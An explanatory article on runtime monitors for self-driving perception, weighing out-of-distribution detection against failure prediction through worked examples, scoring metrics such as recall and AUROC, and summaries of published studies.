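# Should runtime perception monitors detect distribution shift or predict perception failures?

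## What a perception monitor can watch for

A runtime monitor checks another system while it operates and raises an alarm when that system's output looks unreliable. In a self-driving vehicle, it often checks perception, the software that turns camera images and lidar scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into a list of the cars, pedestrians and lane markings around the vehicle. Other software uses that list to plan the vehicle's path, so a mistake in the list can cause a collision.

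Deep neural networks do most of this perception work. Engineers train them on labelled examples instead of writing rules for them, so nobody can say in advance exactly which inputs a given network will get right. Networks also tend to assign high confidence to wrong answers, and testing before release cannot cover every road and every kind of weather. A monitor adds a second safeguard that can catch failures the tests missed.

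Researchers disagree about what the monitor should detect. Some build monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data, because they expect a network to be least reliable on such inputs. Others want monitors to flag wrong perception outputs, whatever the input looks like. Many frames (single camera images or lidar sweeps, the unit most monitors evaluate) meet both criteria, but some meet only one. That difference affects which accidents a monitor can prevent and how often it stops the car unnecessarily.

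### Why a monitor has to infer trouble

A perception monitor cannot directly check whether a pedestrian is standing behind the van, because that is what the network is there to find out. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the true scene is unavailable for comparison while the vehicle drives, so every method of catching errors is indirect. A monitor can compare the output with another sensor's, apply background knowledge such as the laws of motion, or check consistency over time, since a real car does not vanish for one frame and come back. It can also examine how the network arrived at its answer.

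In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) sort monitors by whether they attach to the network's inputs, its activations (the values it computes between input and output), or its outputs. An input monitor easily detects a dirty lens but has no access to the network's particular weaknesses. Activations carry more information but take more computing to process. Output confidence takes little computing to read, but it is least dependable in unfamiliar scenes, where networks are often confident and wrong. They conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks.

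An alarm is useful only if the vehicle responds to it, and the response can itself be dangerous. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that the default for complex vehicles is to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. A handover is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and hard braking may be unsafe on a highway. Waiting for more evidence before raising the alarm also has a drawback, because the car keeps moving in the meantime. Cheng and colleagues give the example of perception running at 10 frames per second. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 metres between frames, so it travels about seven metres if the monitor needs five frames to reach a decision.

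False alarms can do far more harm than a frame-by-frame count suggests. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector, with a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times under smoke, sun flare, sensor faults and similar disturbances, with a monitor that checked image contrast and the consistency of detections from frame to frame. The monitor flagged about three quarters of the frames with a detection error, and its false alarms came to 6.5% of all frames. But it cut the car's driving time by 80% while preventing half of the accidents. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed. In real traffic a car can pull away again, so a false alarm would do less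 harm than in this simulation.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in operation and its training data. An input from outside the training distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD), while one that resembles the training data is called in-distribution, or familiar.

Shifts come in kinds that behave differently. In a covariate shift the scene looks different but contains the same sorts of things: fog, night, a noisy sensor, a new camera. Every object still has a valid label, so the network may well get it right. A novel class is an object type that has no label at all. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes without a dog category. Such a network has to assign the dog's pixels to some other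 class, and cannot be correct about them. Between these lies what they call semantic shift, where a known class turns up in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in a winter coat when the training images all date from summer. A backup sensor or image clean-up can help with fog, but does nothing for the truck. (Deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an input to make the network fail, are usually a separate topic.)

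A detector's output can also be wrong in several ways. It can miss an object, report a ghost object that is not there, put the box in the wrong place or at the wrong size, or name the wrong class. Missed objects and ghosts are clear enough, but a misplaced box is an error only by some stated tolerance. The standard measure is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Most applications accept a detection at 0.5 or above. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, and require 0.7. If a predicted box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to one side, it shares 0.8 of a box's area with the true box and the two together cover 1.2. The result is 0.67, which meets the usual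 threshold but not theirs.

Judging a whole frame requires a further rule, because a frame can contain many objects. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it has any ghost or any miss. That works for their test images, which each show one runway. At a crowded junction with dozens of cars and pedestrians, the same rule could make nearly every frame a failure, usually because of a half-hidden car far down the street. The meaning of "perception failure" therefore depends on the criterion chosen, and two papers on predicting failures may be about quite different things.

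### Familiar or unfamiliar, right or wrong

Once the criterion is in place, every frame falls into one of four cells.

| | Perception output right | Perception output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear day, every car found. An alarm interrupts the drive for nothing; silence is correct. | A clear day, a pedestrian missed. An alarm catches the failure; silence lets it through to the planner. |
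| **Unfamiliar input** | Thick fog, every car found all the same. An alarm reports the fog correctly but rejects a good output; silence keeps the car moving. | An overturned truck, not detected. An alarm catches the failure; silence lets it through to the planner. |

The two targets call for the same behaviour in the top-left and bottom-right cells, but differ in the other two. A flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs raises no alarm when the network misses a pedestrian in clear weather, because nothing about that input is unusual. In the fog, it raises an alarm although the output is fine. Whether that alarm is a mistake is open to dispute. It delays the vehicle, but an engineer may reply that nobody had tested the network in such fog and that its success was luck.

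The absence of an alarm also means something different for each kind of monitor. A shift detector scores how unlike the training data an input is, without reference to the output. If it raises no alarm, the frame resembles the training data, but the output could still be right or wrong. A failure predictor is trained on examples of a model's right and wrong outputs, so no alarm means that the frame shows no sign of the errors in those examples.

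### Two ideal monitors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the distinction into formal terms. Let $f$ be the network and let $\Omega(x)$ be the true answer for an input $x$. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which it is right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The ideal error monitor outputs 0 (accept) when $x$ lies in $D_f$ and 1 (alarm) otherwise. Guérin and colleagues call the task of approximating this monitor out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. For OOD detection, they define the set $D_{ID}$ of all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The ideal OOD monitor outputs 0 when $x$ lies in $D_{ID}$ and 1 otherwise.

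The subscript $f$ matters a great deal. Train another network on the same images and it will make different mistakes, so $D_f$ changes and the ideal error monitor changes with it. $D_{ID}$ stays exactly where it was, since it depends on the task and the data alone. A software update that alters only the network's weights can therefore invalidate a failure predictor while leaving the ideal shift detector untouched. (Many real shift detectors read the network's activations, and those do need refitting.)

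Engineers can't determine membership of either set on the road. They can determine membership of $D_f$ afterwards, using labelled data and a fixed error criterion. Even with labels, $D_{ID}$ has no agreed boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, and no step clearly marks where the photographs stop being familiar. They mention one unambiguous alternative, which is to call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. But that definition depends on the particular network and applies to a batch of frames, so it can't be used to classify a single image.

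Researchers also use the terms differently. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two criteria for scoring a monitor, so the same algorithm can be evaluated on both. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that look only at the input data. They call any method that reads activations or outputs an OMS monitor, because an unusual activation may come from a strange input or from the network misreading an ordinary one. They are right about the causes, but a method that only compares current activations with those from training still measures familiarity. It is clearer to name a monitor by what it tries to detect than by which data it reads.

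An input can also resemble the training data but fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of road, weather, speed and traffic conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. A separate monitor can check those conditions directly. When Dario and colleagues checked their runway training images against the permitted approach angles and distances, only 64% were within the limits.

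### Scoring a monitor

The usual scores can be computed from the table. Monitor recall is the share of perception failures (the right-hand column) that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of frames without a failure (the left-hand column) that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged frames that are failures. Unlike the other two, it drops when failures are rare.

These definitions don't use the rows. Papers on OOD detection often define the same terms using the rows instead of the columns, so "recall" means the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged. A claim of 95% recall can therefore mean that a monitor flags 95% of perception failures or 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and neither implies the other.

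In the runway study, the detector failed on 20.2% of the 2,212 images in the ordinary test set. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series, one for the ODD, one for unusual image statistics and one for unusual values in the network's last layer. Together the monitors caught failures on 9.7% of all images, missed failures on 10.5%, and rejected another 31.1% on which the detector had been correct. This gives a recall of 48%, a false-alarm rate of 39% and a precision of 24%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

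Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Papers often report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it doesn't show how the monitor performs at the one the vehicle will use.

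Suppose monitor A scores 60% of failures above every success and the rest at random among the successes, while monitor B scores 60% of successes below every failure and the rest at random among the failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, so an engineer couldn't use AUROC to choose between them. Monitor A catches 60% of failures with no false alarms, but it would have to flag every frame to catch them all. Monitor B catches every failure at a false-alarm rate of 40%, but it can catch hardly any without false alarms.

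Published results show the same problem. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts missed objects in lidar detection from activations over a short run of frames. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.686 for a single-frame version. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the failures, the false-alarm rate was 75.9%, so a car that slowed down at each of those alarms would rarely drive normally.

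### Four views of the right target

Advocates of shift detection want a monitor to flag unfamiliar inputs, because test results are no reason to trust perception outside the tested conditions. Advocates of failure prediction want it to flag wrong outputs on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, because the planner acts on those outputs. Others would have a performance monitor estimate perception's quality or error rate over a stretch of driving instead of judging single frames. The task-aware view is that a monitor should raise an alarm only for errors that affect the vehicle's behaviour. Missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road does, but mistaking a tree for a street lamp, an example from Ferreira and colleagues, might not.

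## The case for detecting distribution shift

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 100,000 frames of dry daytime driving and find errors on 0.1% of them. That figure is a good estimate of the detector's error rate in dry daytime driving, but not in snow at night, where the rate might be 0.1% or 60%. If 2% of the frames the detector processes come from untested conditions, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.098% to 2.098%, depending almost entirely on how it performs on those frames.

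Advocates of shift detection accept the 0.1%, because the developer measured it and judged it tolerable before release. They object to a car relying on that figure in conditions it doesn't cover. By this standard, an alarm in thick fog is correct even if the network has found every car. Engineers reason the same way when they close a bridge to lorries above its rated load, although many of those lorries would get across.

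Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, connect distribution-shift detection to the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case's claims hold only within the operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues accept that a system may handle an unfamiliar situation well, but the safety case can't guarantee that it will. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also gives input monitoring the role of confirming that operating conditions match training conditions.

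A second argument, often made alongside the one from test evidence, is that a network's accuracy usually drops significantly outside its training domain. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) recommends shift detection partly for this reason. Measurements could refute this claim. The argument from test evidence would hold even if networks coped well with most unfamiliar inputs, because engineers would still not know in advance which ones.

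A distribution-shift monitor must notice when the car has left the tested conditions, and that ability is hard to measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) discusses a component approved for use in Germany. A GPS check can show whether the car is still in Germany, and a statistical check can compare recent inputs with those used in testing. The paper recommends such statistical checks but calls their use in a quantitative safety argument questionable, because developers have representative data only from inside the approved scope.

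### What a shift detector does not need

A shift detector doesn't need examples of failures. A good perception network fails rarely, so collecting enough failures takes a lot of driving and labelling, and some of the most important ones are too dangerous to stage. The developer already has plenty of familiar frames in the training set. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, presented a detector for road-object classifiers that needed no unfamiliar examples in training and no extra computation on the road. They wanted it to trigger a safe fallback mode.

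A shift detector can also react to hazards that nobody foresaw. If a mattress falls off a van, a monitor trained on known errors can respond only if the mattress causes a familiar kind of error. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, give this as their main reason for modelling the training data alone. They took features (activations used as a description of an image) from vision foundation models, large image networks trained on very varied pictures. They then modelled the distribution of those features across the Cityscapes training images and tested whether new images stood out.

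Their best detector did well on some shifts and poorly on others. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 16% of real street images containing unexpected obstacles. It accepted none of the images with dense synthetic fog, but 36% of those with light fog. It caught nearly all the images with synthetic raindrops on the lens, yet accepted 35% of real rainy scenes without such drops. At this threshold, it also raises an alarm on one familiar image in twenty, which is far too many for a car that brakes at each alarm.

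The third practical merit is that engineers don't have to rebuild the monitor whenever the perception network's known errors change. Keser and colleagues' detector takes no input from the perception network, so software updates to the network don't affect it, and it works even if the supplier keeps the network's internals secret.

Detectors that use the network's activations or outputs don't have this advantage. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, all with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Average detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly among the more accurate versions. A developer who retrains a network for accuracy may therefore weaken its detector, and would have to test the detector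 again.

The claim that shift detectors need no unfamiliar data also needs qualifying. Keser and colleagues fitted their model only to familiar images, but their method uses a few unfamiliar ones to choose the threshold. Krumpl and colleagues used both kinds to tune the detectors with adjustable settings.

### One detector, step by step

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a typical shift detector for a network that finds lanes in images from a car's cameras.

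1. They run the training frames through the perception network and record the activations at a chosen layer, which gives a long list of numbers for each frame. They rescale each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training frames.

2. They shorten the list to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training activations vary most and discards the rest. Estimating a density over thousands of dimensions would take far more frames than anyone has.

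3. They fit a probability density to the shortened lists. The density is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $z$ is a frame's list of 128 numbers, $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre, and $\Sigma_k$ records its width along each of the 128 axes. A statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters selects $K$ between 32 and 64.

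4. On the road, the monitor puts each new frame through the first two steps, using the rescaling and directions already fixed, and computes the novelty score $s(z) = -\log p(z)$, called the negative log-likelihood. A frame in a region crowded with training frames gets a low score, and a frame in an empty region gets a high one.

5. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers can set using familiar frames held back from the fitting.

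For example, for a single one-dimensional cluster with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula reduces to $s(z) = z^2/2 + 0.92$. A frame at the centre scores 0.92, a frame one standard deviation away scores 1.42, and a frame four standard deviations away scores 8.92.

To set the threshold, the engineers in this example fit the density to 90% of the training data and keep 10% for calibration. They keep frames recorded close together in time on the same side of the split. Otherwise the calibration set would contain near-copies of frames used in the fitting. Their scores would be too low, so the threshold would be too low and cause extra false alarms on the road.

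If the threshold is the score that 1% of calibration frames exceed, the monitor should flag about 1% of familiar frames. At 10 frames per second, that is one every ten seconds on average, though flagged frames will tend to come in bunches because neighbouring frames look alike. A usable monitor needs a much higher threshold or a rule that raises an alarm only when several frames in a row exceed the threshold. The five steps do not measure whether the network found the lanes.

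Other shift detectors replace the density with a distance from the training activations or with a reconstruction error. For the latter, a network is trained to compress and restore familiar images, and the error measures how badly it restores the new one.

### Uses before and after release

Hodge and colleagues propose using shift detectors long before a car drives on public roads. When engineers specify the system, they say, they should set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, and plan what an alarm will trigger. While engineers assemble the data, a detector can reveal conditions inside the ODD that the training set barely covers, and find images that are mislabelled or don't belong in the set. During training and verification, it can locate regions where the model has learned too little, and its results can inform the decision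 to release the system.

Supporters of shift detection see several uses for it in deployed systems. A single anomalous input calls for an immediate response, such as a fallback or a request for human help. A lasting change in the data calls for retraining and a revised safety case. Engineers should analyse new scenarios afterwards and may add them to the next training set. Changes can be sudden, such as a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse, or slow, such as the growth of crops around a farm robot. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) described an early driving monitor that stored the patterns a network's neurons produced on correctly handled training images. Frequent unseen patterns on the road suggested that the network might need an update.

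The offline uses are the least controversial part of the case, since finding a gap in a training set doesn't require a car to brake. But Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" broadly. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, they count a Chinese sign, which is outside the ODD, a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD but has too few training images, and a sign the model failed to learn because of the training settings its developers chose. The last case is an error on an input the training data covered, so part of what they assign to OOD detection is failure prediction.

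### Where the familiar ends

The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines an OOD point as one whose probability under the training distribution is below some small number $\epsilon$. Guérin and colleagues object that nothing determines where to set such a threshold, and their brightened photographs illustrate the problem. After the first step of brightening, the network was still right about four times in five, so calling those photographs OOD seems premature. After the last step, some photographs are so washed out that Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one still counts as a picture of a dog. They had to pick a level for their own experiments and used the middle one, at which this network was still right more than half the time.

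Human judgment doesn't settle whether an image is out of distribution (OOD), because the images that puzzle people aren't necessarily the ones that networks get wrong. Geometry doesn't settle it either. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that even ordinary test images almost always fall outside the region spanned by the training images. Taken literally, this result means that only the training images are certainly in distribution. The objection is weaker for novel classes, because an object is OOD if the network has no label for it.

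One reply is to take the boundary from the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers specify limits such as a maximum rainfall or a permitted region, and a rain sensor or GPS receiver can often check them. But the monitor then detects departures from the ODD rather than from the training data, and a rare traffic sign can be well within the ODD yet missing from the training data. The ODD also lists only the conditions somebody thought of, so a monitor that checks nothing else cannot react to unforeseen hazards.

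Another reply is to define the boundary by the accuracy limit that Guérin and colleagues mention for whole sets of images. With a limit of 75%, the boundary falls between the first and second steps of brightening. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) suggests applying the idea to single frames by choosing the novelty threshold so that the network's error rate on accepted frames stays below a limit. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) goes further, calling "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and redefining it by how well models perform on a sample.

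Anyone who draws the boundary by accuracy largely agrees with Guérin and colleagues, who regard OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection. Engineers need labelled frames to place that boundary, and it moves whenever they change the network. The detector still has a practical advantage, because engineers need labelled errors only to choose one threshold, not to train the whole monitor.

An advocate of detecting shift can also avoid defining where familiar conditions end. The lane detector's threshold, for example, comes from a tolerable alarm rate on familiar frames. An alarm then means only that the frame is stranger than, say, 99.9% of the calibration frames, and someone still has to judge whether the test results apply to it.

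### Whether these detectors measure novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that the most popular detectors don't measure novelty, because these detectors rely on the features or confidence of a classifier trained only on familiar classes.

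A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs needs to learn only features that separate the two, perhaps the shape of the ears. If an airplane shares the cat-like feature, the classifier will label it a cat with high confidence, and the features it extracts from the airplane will lie among those of the cats. A detector that looks for distant features will therefore miss the airplane, as will one that looks for low confidence. These detectors measure whether the features are unusual or the classifier is uncertain which label applies, which is different from measuring whether the input comes from a different distribution.

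Li and colleagues built small versions of this case. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a standard distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

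Larger classifiers had the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained or tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, about two thirds of unfamiliar ones. Low confidence was also a poor sign of novelty, because many familiar photographs contain several objects and leave the classifier unsure which label to give.

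To find out how much a better score could help, researchers trained a simple classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with access to the unfamiliar images, which no real detector has, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder sets. Selecting only the most useful feature directions improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions also required the unfamiliar images. Directions chosen for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

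Li and colleagues also found shortcomings in the usual remedies. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar examples in training resembled those met later, which they consider unrealistic for driving. Training a network to be unsure about outliers lowered its accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under changed conditions such as noise. Larger models helped, but even the largest they tested had an error of over 5% that no score based on its features could remove.

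The lane detector described above fits a density, and Li and colleagues criticise density models separately. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is OOD depends on a ratio:

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A density model estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data form a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar data form one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. An exact model of the familiar data scores points by their distance from 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although unfamiliar points almost never occur at −2. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left ranks points as more suspicious the further right they lie, which is the best possible order. The AUROC is about 0.86 for the exact model and 0.92 for the wrong one.

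The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to an ImageNet classifier's features, then made the fit worse in stages. Detection of unfamiliar images improved at every stage. Tuning a shift detector to fit the familiar data better may therefore make it worse at detecting shift.

The density criticism is less damaging to the argument from test evidence, however. To compute the full ratio, engineers would have to describe the unfamiliar inputs in advance, which they can't do for hazards nobody foresaw. A low $p(x)$ still indicates that few training frames resembled this one, and if the test set came from the same driving, few test frames did either. In the one-dimensional example, a point at −2 is familiar but rare, and an alarm there is defensible because there is little evidence about such points. The criticism of features is harder to answer. If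 the network's activations for an overturned truck resemble those for ordinary road, every score computed from them will count the wrong frames as similar.

Taking the features from a different network partly solves the problem, and Keser and colleagues' results suggest that it can work in driving. They fitted the same kind of density to features from two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other, CLIP, on a wide range of images paired with text. On the real obstacle images, the AUROC was 0.76 with the ImageNet features and 0.90 with CLIP's. On dense synthetic fog, the ImageNet features did better, with 0.92 against 0.85 for CLIP's. An engineer choosing the features therefore has to guess which kinds of novelty the car will meet.

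## The case for predicting errors

A car gets into danger when its planner acts on a wrong list of objects, whether or not the frame behind that list looked familiar. In 2018 an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman cite that crash to explain why perception faults matter in their survey of perception monitors, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. They warn that out-of-distribution detection may not be enough, because perception also gets familiar scenes wrong.

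Networks get many unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, so Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a poor proxy for predicting errors. On their account, researchers took it up because they believed that a network works correctly on inputs like those in its training set and fails on others.

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitor designers have no good reason to use distribution shift as a proxy for perception errors, because they can measure the errors directly. Designers can run the network on labelled test sets and count how many of its errors a monitor flags. In the paper's experiments, even a simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector usually let some errors through.

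An advocate of shift detection can fairly reply that labelled data don't cover untested conditions, so a monitor's recall on a test set is also only a stand-in for its recall on the road. Ferreira and colleagues, whose team shares several members with Guérin's, accept part of this. They want a monitor's test to include every hazard that the safety analysis identifies, because the monitor may catch errors well under one hazard and badly under another. Such a test still leaves out hazards that nobody identified, but so do tests of shift detectors, because somebody has to choose the unfamiliar images.

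### A test that any monitor can take

Guérin and colleagues use out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection as a standard for judging any monitor, including a shift detector, not as a new kind of monitor. To judge the lane monitor that fits a density to training activations, for example, an engineer could run it on labelled frames, find the ones where the network got the lanes wrong, and compute the share of those with a high novelty score. If that share is large and false alarms are few, the shift detector is a good error detector and the engineer can keep it.

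They also do not recommend failure predictors, and they consider only monitors that engineers fit without examples of failure. Even if monitors should be judged by how well they detect errors, training them on past errors may not be the best way to make them good at this, so the case for trained predictors needs separate evidence.

Engineers build even a simple monitor differently depending on whether they judge it by how well it detects novelty or errors. One of the image classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A novelty detector should treat those images as familiar because they are training data, but an error detector should reject them. Leaving them out of the familiar set raised one monitor's recall slightly and barely reduced its precision.

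Engineers who accept this argument can still monitor for unusual inputs. Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, keep an OOD monitor in their runway system to complement the other two monitors.

### How much a perfect shift detector can catch

In a hypothetical example, a car processes 10,000 frames, 1,000 of them from shifted conditions. Perception fails on 2% of the familiar frames and 15% of the shifted ones, for a total of 330 errors, 180 on familiar frames and 150 on shifted ones.

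A perfect shift detector flags exactly the 1,000 shifted frames. It catches 150 of the 330 errors (45%), and 850 of its alarms (85%) fall on frames that perception handled correctly. An imperfect failure predictor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 264 errors and raises 967 false alarms among the 9,670 correct frames, for 1,231 alarms in total.

If only the error rates change, to 0.2% on familiar frames and 60% on shifted ones, the familiar frames produce 18 errors and the shifted frames produce 600. The shift detector still raises 1,000 alarms, but it now catches 600 of the 618 errors.

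| Error rate, familiar / shifted | Monitor | Errors caught | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 15% | Perfect shift detector | 150 of 330 (45%) | 1,000 | 850 |
| 2% / 15% | Failure predictor | 264 of 330 (80%) | 1,231 | 967 |
| 0.2% / 60% | Perfect shift detector | 600 of 618 (97%) | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.2% / 60% | Failure predictor | 494 of 618 (80%) | 1,432 | 938 |

In general, let $s$ be the share of shifted frames, $e_S$ the error rate on them and $e_F$ the error rate on familiar frames. The recall of a perfect shift detector is

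$$\text{recall} = \frac{s\,e_S}{s\,e_S + (1-s)\,e_F}$$

and its precision is simply $e_S$. With a tenth of the frames shifted, it needs an error rate 36 times as high on shifted frames as on familiar ones to match the failure predictor's 80% recall. If perception fails on 2% of familiar frames, that means failing on 72% of shifted ones. When only one frame in a hundred is shifted, the ratio has to be 396, which is impossible at a familiar error rate of 2%.

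The example favours the shift detector by making it perfect. It also favours the failure predictor, by assuming that its recall is the same in conditions it never trained on. Suppose instead that the predictor still catches 80% of familiar errors but only 30% of shifted ones. With the first pair of error rates it catches 189 of 330, still more than the shift detector. With the second pair it catches 194 of 618, and the shift detector wins by a wide margin. (Running both monitors with the first pair would catch 294 of the 330, but they would flag 2,026 frames, one in five.)

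Whether a monitor should detect distribution shift or predict failures depends on how often the car meets shifted conditions, how much worse perception performs in them, and how well a failure predictor works there. Engineers can measure all three, at least in conditions where they can collect and label data.

### How researchers taught monitors to predict failure

A failure predictor learns from past outputs, so it needs labels that show which ones were wrong. An early predictor, described by Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) in *Introspective Perception*, got these labels from a second sensor. The team used a small drone that flew through dense forest and estimated depth from a single forward camera. For training flights, they mounted a stereo pair beside that camera, two cameras that measure distance by comparing their views, and treated the stereo depth as the truth. They scored each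 image by the share of possible flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged clear or blocked. This produced 60,000 labelled images without hand annotation.

The predictor used only the images and the motion between them. When its failure score passed 0.5, the drone moved sideways or vertically for three seconds to get a different view. The drone flew on a light tether at 1.5 metres per second. With the predictor, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in, significantly further than without it. The predictor also picked out bad images better than the depth system's own uncertainty estimate did. Daftry and colleagues called failure prediction "introspection", as do many later papers, and they meant it to catch familiar but difficult images as well as unfamiliar ones.

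Researchers usually judge a car's object detector against boxes drawn by human annotators, and they need a rule for deciding whether the detector failed on a given frame. *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, 2021) bases that decision on mean average precision (mAP). Average precision is a score between 0 and 1 for one class of object, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Rahman's monitor uses the detector's internal features to predict when a frame's mAP will fall below a critical threshold.

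Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, set that threshold at 0.5. They took activations from the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts image features, and zeroed all but the strongest. They then trained a second network to identify error frames from the remaining activations. They tested it on KITTI, which contains street scenes from Karlsruhe, Germany, and on BDD, a larger and more varied American dataset. On BDD, with one of the detectors tested, the second network missed 11% of error frames. Another monitor, which reduced the same activations to simple statistics, missed 20%, although its AUROC was higher (0.84 against 0.81).

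Because mAP averages across classes, it can hide a dangerous miss. Suppose a detector finds every car in a frame but only one of two pedestrians. It scores 1 for vehicles and about 0.5 for people, so the mAP is about 0.75 and the frame counts as fine, even if the missed pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. In one KITTI frame that Yatbaz and colleagues examined, the detector missed a cyclist, yet the frame was labelled "no error". They think such a miss could cause a crash.

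Their results also depended heavily on the mAP threshold used to define failure. When they raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, with the same type of detector and the same KITTI data, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.64. Stricter thresholds count subtler errors as failures, such as a missed car in the distance, and change the proportion of frames classed as failures. An AUROC for failure prediction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how failure was defined.

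### Layer Feature Attention

*LFA*, short for Layer Feature Attention (Keser and Knoll, 2026), replaces mAP with a stricter label and uses more of the network. Keser also led the earlier benchmark that tested shift detectors on features from foundation models.

Keser and Knoll first train an object detector on driving images, freeze its weights so that its mistakes stay the same, and run it on labelled frames it was not trained on. Held-out frames are essential because a network makes far fewer mistakes on images it has learned from. The classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, or about 0.25%, failed on about 6% of its test images. A predictor trained on the detector's own training frames would have few errors to learn from, and those might not resemble the errors the detector makes on the road.

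The label comes from matching each detection to the annotated object of the same class that it overlaps most. The match is accepted if the intersection over union is at least 0.5. If any annotated object in the frame is left without a match, the frame is labeled "error". A frame with six well-placed cars is therefore still an error if the box around its only pedestrian has an intersection over union of 0.45 with the true box. Detections of objects that aren't there don't affect the label. A frame in which the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road counts as "no error", so this monitor isn't trained to prevent phantom braking.

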